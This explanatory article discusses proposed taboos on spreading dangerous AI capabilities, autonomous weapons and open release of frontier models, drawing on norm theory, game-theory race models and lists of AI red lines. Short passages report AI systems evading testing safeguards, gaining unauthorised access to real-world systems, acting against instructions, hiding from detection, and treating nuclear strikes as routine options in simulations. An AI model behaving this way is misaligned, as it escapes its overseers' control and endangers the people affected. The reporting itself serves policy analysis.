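# Taboos in the AI arms race: norms against spreading dangerous capabilities, militarising AI and openly releasing frontier models

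## What is a taboo, and which ones have been proposed for AI?

A taboo is a prohibition so strong that people who could break it do not normally consider doing so. Since the mid-2010s, AI researchers, campaigners and some governments have called for roughly similar prohibitions on certain uses and releases of AI, often modelled on those against poison gas or nuclear weapons. One proposal would stop the spread of dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities of an AI model that could help cause mass harm. For example, a company could not sell unrestricted access to a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Another would bar AI from commanding weapons, so no army could send out a drone that chooses and kills human targets on its own. A third would bar companies from posting the files of their most capable models for anyone to download. This overlaps with the first proposal, since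 publishing a model is also the quickest way to spread its capabilities.

### Norms, stigma, red lines and treaties

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour that actors expect each other to follow, whether or not it is law. For example, by the late 1990s many governments held that a decent army does not lay anti-personnel landmines. States can write a norm into a treaty, as they did with the Ottawa treaty of 1997, but a treaty binds only the states that join it.

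Stigma is the social and reputational damage an actor suffers for breaking a norm. The United States refused to support the Ottawa treaty and kept relying on mines in South Korea, but it repeatedly explained why it had to. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, take those explanations as evidence that a norm existed, because without one the United States would not have needed to justify itself.

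A red line is a stated limit that its author proposes as binding whatever the benefits of crossing it. A government would draw one by promising never to lay mines, even to stop an invasion, and could do so quickly and alone. A taboo requires other people to share the belief that an act is off limits, and it keeps them from even considering the act. If mines had been taboo in Washington, planners would not have listed them as an option for Korea.

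### What makes a prohibition a taboo

The usual reference point is political scientist Nina Tannenwald's work on nuclear weapons, which began with a 1999 article on American decisions not to use them. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief about the act, so the fact that nobody has used the bomb since 1945 would not by itself establish it. People associate the act with danger and expect awful or unpredictable consequences if anyone commits it. A small battlefield strike violates the taboo as clearly as the destruction of a city, and a single violation puts everyone in a new world. Over time, people come to take the inhibition for granted.

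None of this followed from the technology. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the use of nuclear weapons would become accepted throughout the world. Political leaders were already speaking of a taboo in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use. Tannenwald argues that such talk can affect choices, because people act according to how they define a situation. This gives some reason to think that talking about an AI taboo could help create one.

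Realists, who explain state behaviour by power and interest, would explain all this as ordinary prudence. Tannenwald replies that the American government resisted the taboo for years because it wanted to stay free to rely on its nuclear arsenal, while a protest movement and states without nuclear weapons pushed for it. This is good evidence about where the taboo came from, but weaker evidence of how much the taboo itself restrains governments in a crisis, when prudence usually restrains them too.

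The simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) illustrate reasoning without a taboo. The language models Claude and Gemini produced text that discussed nuclear strikes in purely instrumental terms, as legitimate strategic options. GPT-5.2's output was more restrained. It limited strikes to military targets and presented them as controlled or "one-time", but it never expressed horror at the act. That restraint might count as a norm about how to use nuclear weapons, but it falls short of a taboo because strikes remained an option.

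Company policies can also fall short of a taboo, because a prohibition that a firm can reconsider and drop is only a rule. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models and have since removed the restriction.

Taboos also tend to forbid more than the harm they guard against. *A case for AI taboos*, Schneider's essay about everyday habits such as passing off raw chatbot output as advice, gives the example of religions that forbid all statues to prevent the worship of some. People judge badly when tempted, so the culture draws the line well short of the danger. Schneider adds that a taboo works only if violators face some penalty. By the same logic, a taboo on publication in frontier AI would stop many harmless releases along with the dangerous ones, and its supporters would have to defend that loss openly.

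### How a norm takes hold

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle of norms in three stages. In the first, advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments one at a time. Their model case is Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which other governments adopt it without much pressure at home because they want to belong, look legitimate and be well thought of. In the last stage, the norm becomes habit and is no longer debated. A taboo in Tannenwald's sense is a norm at or near this last stage.

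Norms can spread very slowly at first. Finnemore and Sikkink count more than eighty years from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until twenty states had given women the vote, around 1930. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The norm against landmines spread faster. About 60 states backed a ban by May 1997, and by their count 124 had joined the treaty that December. In both cases the tipping point came when roughly a third of the world's states had accepted the norm. This pattern comes from only a few cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict it. Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement failed, even though it shared many of its organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage.

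Which states support a norm matters as well as how many, because some are "critical", meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain, both producers of landmines, were critical to the mine ban. But not every great power has to agree. Petrova, who studied the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, argues that these norms took off partly because the United States, Russia and China opposed them. How well this applies to AI depends on the proposal. A mine ban without the United States still keeps mines out of the ground in the countries that join, but a norm against publishing powerful models would fail even in the countries that follow it if one capable developer ignored it, since everyone could then download that developer's model.

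Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear, specific norms do better than vague ones, and that campaigns spread well across cultures when they concern bodily harm to innocent people and the causal chain between the act and the injury is short. An AI-controlled weapon that kills a bystander fits that description. Publishing a model fits it much less well, because somebody has to download the files, remove any safeguards, and then carry out an attack that may also need materials and skill. Advocates of a taboo on open release therefore have a harder time making their case vivid.

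### Open and closed models, and the five acts a norm can forbid

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training a model produces its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service, where it can refuse requests and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model, and no one can recall the copies.

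AI is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian uses and harmful or military ones. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) gives the standard example that a model which helps design drugs may also help design a pathogen. It adds that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are out. Dual use makes it hard to draw a clear line around the technology as a whole, so a taboo on AI needs to apply to a specific act. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) judges that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI would be extremely difficult, whereas chemical and nuclear weapons are at least partly separable from the civilian industries behind them.

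A taboo could forbid any of five acts: developing a thing, possessing it, transferring it, publishing it or using it. Existing norms forbid different ones. The nuclear taboo covers use but not possession. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most states to possess nuclear weapons, but it lets five keep theirs for the time being and forbids those five to transfer them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies much earlier, from development and production onward, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* sets out.

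A ban on development is the most demanding kind of taboo, and precedents for it are easy to overstate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against AI far beyond human ability, would ban both developing and deploying it, and cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a technology before it exists. But the text it quotes from that protocol forbids using and transferring such lasers, not developing them. Human cloning may be a better example. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), a supporter of stopping superintelligence said that companies left cloning alone even though there was a great deal of money to be made from it.

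These weapons treaties do not address publishing separately. Publishing amounts to a transfer to every possible recipient at once, including people the publisher would never choose to supply.

| Proposal | Acts it forbids | What it leaves alone | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spreading of dangerous capabilities | Transferring; also publishing, where the weights carry the capability | Development and possession by those who already have the capability | AI developers, and the states that host or supply them |
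| No AI in command of weapons | Using; in stricter versions also developing and transferring | Military AI that leaves the decision to kill with a person | Armed forces; in stricter versions also arms makers and researchers |
| No open release of frontier models | Publishing | Development, possession, and access through a closed service | Any company, university or state agency able to train such a model |

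The proposals also differ in how clearly they define a violation. A company has either posted a model's weights or it hasn't, but whether the model counts as "frontier" is a matter of judgement. The meaning of "dangerous capability" depends on tests and thresholds, and the meaning of "in command" depends on how much a human operator really decides.

### From the 2015 letter to the language of red lines

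The weapons proposal reached a wide public in July 2015, when the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, helped to organise it. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 from others; the total has since passed 34,000. *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, which excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The signatories' central argument was that if any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race was virtually inevitable, with each side building faster because it expected the others to do so. They wrote that the weapons would become as common as the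 Kalashnikov rifle because building them requires no rare materials. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They also appealed to professional pride, comparing themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons and did not want others to tarnish their field.

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), drawn up around a conference in California, stated that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." A separate principle asked teams developing AI to cooperate so as not to cut corners on safety. In an interview for *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Dan Weld complained that the arms-race principle had no operational form. A race involves at least two sides, and each can say that the other is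 the one racing. This is a serious problem for any proposed taboo, because people can be shamed only for an act that a single actor can commit and others can recognise.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) came closer to a taboo. It said that machines should never be left to decide whether a person dies, called for "stigmatizing" the arms race, and committed its signatories not to take part in developing, manufacturing, trading or using such weapons.

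That pledge seeks a taboo in substance but does not use the word, and few advocates do. One exception is *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA). It takes the nuclear taboo as a reason to build global frameworks that morally discourage dangerous AI development. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists stigmatising irresponsible practices among the tools open to civil society. Advocates more often talk of red lines, bans or non-proliferation, which can be quite different from a taboo. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* favours "NPT+", a regime of non-proliferation plus norms of use, as the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful technologies of military value. Such a regime lets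 some actors keep a capability it denies to others, so only passing the capability on, or using it in certain ways, could become taboo.

The 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence only partly resembles a taboo. One supporter, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls building it immoral, as a taboo would imply, but the statement would allow the prohibition to be lifted given scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Most proposals on open-weight models are even less like taboos. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on a risk assessment of each model, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a similar scheme in which some weights might go only to verified users. Under both schemes, developers would weigh each release. A taboo would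 rule out such case-by-case judgement, so the word fits only the view that no frontier weights should be published at all, however useful a particular release might be.

Concern for reputation at first makes a taboo on AI harder to establish. *The Tragedy of Productivity* rates the reputational damage from chemical and biological weapons as high, from nuclear weapons as mixed, and from AI as low, because leading in AI brings prestige and holding back can look like weakness.

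## Why do rivals keep racing, and what could a taboo change?

Two rivals can both want to avoid a race and still end up racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A small example with made-up numbers shows why it happens and how much stigma it would take to stop it.

### A game between two countries

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to race, by building drones that choose and kill human targets on their own, or to show restraint by not building them. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they have spent heavily and made an accidental war more likely without either gaining an advantage. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

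| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each country would still gain by breaking it.

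A taboo would penalise racing. Allies might pull back, engineers might resign, or voters might turn on the government. If this stigma lowers a racing country's payoff by c, racing alone yields 4 − c and racing against another racer yields 2 − c.

If the stigma c is below 1, leaders may dislike the criticism, but they still race. When c is 0.5, for example, racing yields 3.5 if the rival holds back, compared with 3 for holding back too. If the rival races, racing yields 1.5, compared with 0 for holding back.

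When c is between 1 and 2, each country's best choice depends on what the other does. With c at 1.5, racing alone gives A 2.5, so A prefers restraint if B restrains. Racing against a racer gives A 0.5, so A prefers to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by switching alone, and which one occurs depends on trust. If A believes that B will restrain with probability p, restraint gives A 3p on average and racing gives it 2p + 2 − c, so A should restrain when p is above 2 − c. A needs to be more than 90% sure that B will restrain when c is 1.1, but only more than 10% sure when c is 1.9.

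Once c is above 2, restraint is the dominant strategy. Even a country that expects its rival to race would rather fall behind than bear the stigma. This case comes closest to a full taboo, since leaders no longer need to guess what the other side will do.

For AI in general, the prestige of leading may currently put c below zero.

### How secrecy and bad company weaken stigma

Others can shame a country for racing only if they find out about it. If the chance of that is q, the expected penalty for racing is q times the stigma, c. Mutual restraint then becomes stable when c exceeds 1/q, and restraint becomes dominant when c exceeds 2/q. With q at 0.4, these thresholds are 2.5 and 5. A stigma of 2.2 would stop both countries if they could see each other's programmes, but at q = 0.4 the expected penalty is only 0.88, so both race.

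AI is fairly easy to hide. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that states can copy and conceal code in ways they can't with missiles. She calls openness about AI "a genuine prisoner's dilemma", because a state that reveals its systems may lose out to one that hides them.

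The chance of discovery, q, also depends on which act the taboo forbids. Posting a model's weights is public, so q is close to 1 unless the publisher hides its identity. A private sale of the same weights could stay secret for years. An army whose software chose a target can claim that an officer chose it, and outsiders may have no way to tell.

So far, each racer has lost c whatever the other country did. Real stigma may depend on how others behave, since it is hard to shame a government for something that most governments do. Suppose a country loses c only if it races while its rival restrains. Racing alone still yields 4 − c, but racing against a racer yields the full 2, which beats the 0 from restraining alone, so mutual racing stays stable however large c is. A large c still helps, because A should now restrain when p is above 2/(1 + c), which is 50% for a c of 3 and 20% for a c of 9.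 But this threshold never reaches zero, so enough distrust will always set off a race.

The same reasoning applies to a larger group of countries if the stigma deters them only while most comply. A few open violations make everyone expect less compliance. Some governments then give up on restraint, and each one that does weakens the stigma further. This reverses the norm cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink described, and the taboo can collapse about as quickly as it spread.

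AI companies have written similar conditions into their own rules. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their 2025 safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

### A model of cutting corners

In the game above, a country chooses whether to race, but AI developers more often choose how much testing to skip. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice for several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

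Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It also picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

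Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e to it, where e is enmity. But it also accepts slightly more risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. The risk of disaster, 1 − s, therefore rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls when µ is larger, which means that skill counts for more relative to corner-cutting.

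With µ set at 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know, and how hostile they are | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capabilities, e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody knows all capabilities, e = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody knows any capabilities, e = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Everybody knows all capabilities, e = 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk of disaster because a leader who sees a close rival feels pressure to cut safety. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the winner runs a 90% risk of disaster.

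When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters enough, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume one finish line, one winner, equal enmity between all teams and precautions that always slow a team down. The teams go straight to the equilibrium without bargaining or learning, and no government or public punishes a reckless one. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and this may be a serious omission. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning that officials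 in an AI race could reason like the Cold War hawks whose slogan was "Better dead than Red".

The model offers general guidance on where to intervene. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would reduce enmity or the number of teams. A taboo on skipping safety tests would instead penalise the corner-cutting itself.

Their result about information is a problem for any taboo, though. Outsiders can only stigmatise violations they can see, but teams take more risks when they can see how close their rivals are. Kreps worries more that states unable to see each other's progress will misjudge it and stumble into a war. In principle, an inspector could report whether a team broke the rules without revealing how strong it is. States have tried to separate those two kinds of information for a century, usually without success.

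### Why arms control is rare

Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreement, yet such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors look everywhere, but that the inspectors would then also learn how to attack it. The paper therefore considers fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation.

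In their model, a deal has to meet two conditions. The chance that monitoring catches cheating must be high enough to deter it. Monitoring must also not reveal so much that the side doing it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. More access makes cheating easier to catch but also reveals more, so sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. If inspections revealed only whether the other side was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

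After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and some of the palaces that inspectors needed to search were his homes. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

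Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them. They agreed on no limits for aircraft or armies, because checking those would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

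The United States and the Soviet Union eventually found a way to inspect intermediate-range missiles. Talks in the early 1980s stalled over an American proposal for inspections at any time and place, which American officials later decided they could not accept themselves. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower checks. American negotiators had proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

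Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, especially hawks who distrust any deal. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block deals only because governments refuse the intrusive monitoring that would reassure the hawks. This seems plausible for Iraq and interwar Britain, where officials discussed the danger of inspection in private. It is harder to show that politics would not have obstructed a deal if inspection had been safe.

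In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look so alike that an inspector might need to see algorithms, training data and military plans. To ease this problem, Coe and Vaynman point to a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, and to better sensors that work from outside the country. Kreps suggests tracking computing power and energy use. Each of these measures could raise q in the game above while revealing less than a full inspection would.

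### Is there a race at all?

Everything so far takes for granted that racing pays and that the rivals believe they are in a race. Critics dispute both.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that leading in AI is worth less than it seems because the race has no end point and rivals catch up. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival four months later. Competitors also train their models on each other's outputs. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models by three Chinese companies to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the game, mutual restraint would be stable without any stigma if rivals' ability to catch up cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Some leads do last, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. An AI that kept improving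 itself might also create a lasting lead, though Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns.

Rendall and colleagues argue that the payoffs for racing should be lower still, because whoever builds superintelligence might lose control of it. If the payoff fell to 2 for racing alone and −1 for mutual racing, each side would do better to hold back whatever the other did, even with no taboo. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's safety grows with its lead, which gives his argument some support. But a lead helps only if it lasts and the leader slows down, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would slow down.

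The second dispute is about China. Much of the American debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that a race to AGI has begun. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main national AI strategy never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The Chinese government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably require. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the real race as one between companies based mostly in the United States.

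This evidence is limited, because a government that wanted to win in secret would not say so in a published plan. China's latest five-year plan also mentions exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build it.

Whatever China intends, American officials and companies have used the race as an argument against safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice" and cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. In 2024, according to Transformer, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further when he ordered the military to adopt AI, saying that "the risks of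 not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that an arms race doesn't have to lower standards. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed formal limits on acceptable risk during the nuclear race. For nuclear power, he proposed a ceiling equal to the risks of ordinary life, or about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now invoke a race with China to avoid such limits, and that unreliable military AI would weaken the United States. They make a good case that people use the argument this way. It is less clear how much stricter standards would be without it, since companies also have commercial reasons to hurry.

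The usual reply is that the competition is real. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) reported that Chinese developers had closed the gap with American ones, with substantial help from the Communist Party. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and AGI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and its risks are real but questions the belief that whoever gets there first wins permanently. Even Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies get.

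The pressure is easier to document among companies. Brundage observes that AI companies sometimes held finished models back for many months around 2023, while by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test a model. Better testing methods explain some of the change, but Brundage doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

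There is good evidence of competition and much weaker evidence of a Chinese sprint for superintelligence. A taboo's success may depend more on what each side believes about the other than on what the other is doing. When stigma is moderate, a country holds back only if it trusts its rival enough to do the same, and constant talk of a race lowers that trust whether or not the talk is accurate. Arbel and Tokson warn that such talk could bring about the race it describes, as do Rendall and colleagues. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House had published a plan whose first line declared a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Trust can also be misplaced, and in the game a country that holds back because it wrongly believes its rival is doing so gets 0, when it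 could have had 2 by racing.

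## Which AI capabilities would be off-limits, and who has agreed?

A taboo must forbid an act that rivals can recognise. Since 2024 scientists and campaigners have drawn up several lists of red lines for AI. The lists share a few items, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, but the wording differs, and no international agreement has adopted any list in full.

### Three lists of red lines

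The oldest of these, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing held by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Chinese and Western scientists. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed it, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying. The statement proposes five limits as a way for countries to coordinate.

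A year later nine members of a World Economic Forum council on AI, including Stuart Russell, published nine more detailed examples in the Forum's *AI red lines*. The best-known list belongs to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its organisers launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and it has more than 300 prominent signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai is among the organisations behind it.

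| Subject | IDAIS | World Economic Forum | Global Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | No substantial increase in anyone's ability to design them | No helping malicious actors to develop them | No deploying systems that help develop them |
| Cyberattacks | No ability to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | No breaking into computer systems | No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
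| Self-copying | No copying or improving itself without human approval and help | No autonomous copying | No developing or deploying systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without authorisation |
| Human control | No undue gain in power | Not listed | No system that people cannot shut down at once; no AI authority over nuclear launch |
| Killing | Not listed | No physical attacks on people, except possibly in regulated military use | No lethal weapons without meaningful human control |
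| Deception | No misleading designers or regulators about the other red lines | No posing as a human | No posing as a human; no mass manipulation by superhuman persuasion |
| Surveillance | Not listed | No unauthorised monitoring | No mass surveillance or social scoring |
| Other harms | Not listed | No defamation, leaking of private information or discrimination | No sexual abuse material or hidden manipulation of children |

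Only the IDAIS signatories put their list forward as a proposal. The organisers of the Global Call do not endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The World Economic Forum group likewise said that listing an item did not mean it wanted a law against it. The hundreds of people who signed the Global Call agreed that there should be red lines without agreeing where to draw them.

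The organisers report that the same six subjects kept coming up at six workshops in five countries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Agreement on subjects is a start, but people who already favour red lines are more likely to attend a workshop about them.

### Limits on people and limits on machines

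Some of these limits apply to how people use AI, and others to what AI systems do. A police force that runs a mass surveillance programme breaks a limit on use. An AI agent breaks a limit on behaviour if, in the World Economic Forum group's example, it spies on someone through a webcam while carrying out a legitimate request. A rule about users would not cover this, because nobody asked the agent to spy. The group expects governments to enforce limits on use mainly by punishing violators afterwards, as with other laws on human conduct. To enforce limits on behaviour, regulators could also set design requirements and demand evidence of safety before a system goes into service.

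The lists also limit what AI systems are able to do, which is stricter than limiting what they actually do. Under the IDAIS wording, no AI system should "be able to" carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. A model that could do so but never did would break that rule but comply with the World Economic Forum's rule against breaking into computers. The Global Call puts both kinds of limit under the heading of behaviour.

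Stigma works best against the use of a dangerous capability, because there is an obvious person to blame. Shame won't deter an AI system from copying itself, and its developer can call the episode an accident. A taboo would therefore have to attach to a human decision that led to the copying, such as releasing a model without good evidence that it was safe. The IDAIS signatories moved in this direction by putting the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's follow-up, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asked developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines.

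The World Economic Forum group wanted red lines to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons fits all three criteria well, and the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. A ban on AI discrimination fits them poorly because countries protect different groups. The group admitted that several of its examples did not fully meet the criteria.

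One of the nine lines may already have been crossed. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), national leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They asked for mandatory testing and shared incident reports, as one might after a series of industrial accidents. These requests are sensible, but if the leaders had regarded the act as taboo, they would probably have demanded that the systems responsible be withdrawn.

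### The broadest version: no superintelligence

In a statement of October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a prohibition of their own.

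Supporters of a ban on development argue that a list of off-limits capabilities can cover only dangers somebody has thought of. A system far more capable than its makers might do harm in ways no list includes, and if it escaped control, nobody could enforce the list. Bengio gave this worry some support in September 2026, when he told the UN Security Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A ban would also apply before anyone had a finished system to misuse or steal.

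At the same meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could be aligned, monitored and kept safe. This is close to the first condition in the 2025 statement, but the statement requires a consensus among scientists. A company judging its own evidence has a reason to be lenient.

Critics reply that nobody can enforce a ban on something so poorly defined. There is no agreed test for whether a model is superintelligent, and developers cannot tell beforehand which training run would produce one that is. Regulators might therefore stop a good deal of ordinary research if they are cautious, or act too late if they are lax. A long prohibition could also postpone discoveries like the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described to the Security Council, a molecular machine that might prove useful in gene therapy.

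The objection with the most political weight is that rivals would gain from one country's restraint. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development on the ground that this would help China catch up. In the game described earlier, a country that adopted a prohibition alone would get 0. Rendall and colleagues reply that the risk of losing control changes the payoffs, but this works only if both governments believe it, and Trump's public statements suggest that he does not.

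The problem of defining "superintelligence" is easier to solve than the rivalry, since a treaty could list measurable abilities instead. But each ability would need a test, and even the most widely accepted item on the lists is hard to test for.

### A worked example: help with biological weapons

All three lists forbid AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Amodei told the Security Council that a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons was a narrow agreement all countries could support. Under the IDAIS version, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" weapons of mass destruction. To apply it, a regulator would have to decide which actors count, how to measure their ability and how large an increase is substantial. The World Economic Forum group acknowledged that what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and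 already knows.

A randomised trial could settle these questions. The rule below is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

| Question | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Biology graduates with no experience of the relevant laboratory work, split at random into two groups |
| What does the trial measure? | The share of each group that completes a project with a harmless organism, needing skills similar to those for a dangerous one |
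| What is the baseline? | One group has the internet and a library but no AI model; the other has the model as well |
| Which version do they use? | The model with its safeguards removed |
| Who runs the trial? | A public body with full access to the model and no stake in the result |
| What counts as crossing the line? | The model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points or more |

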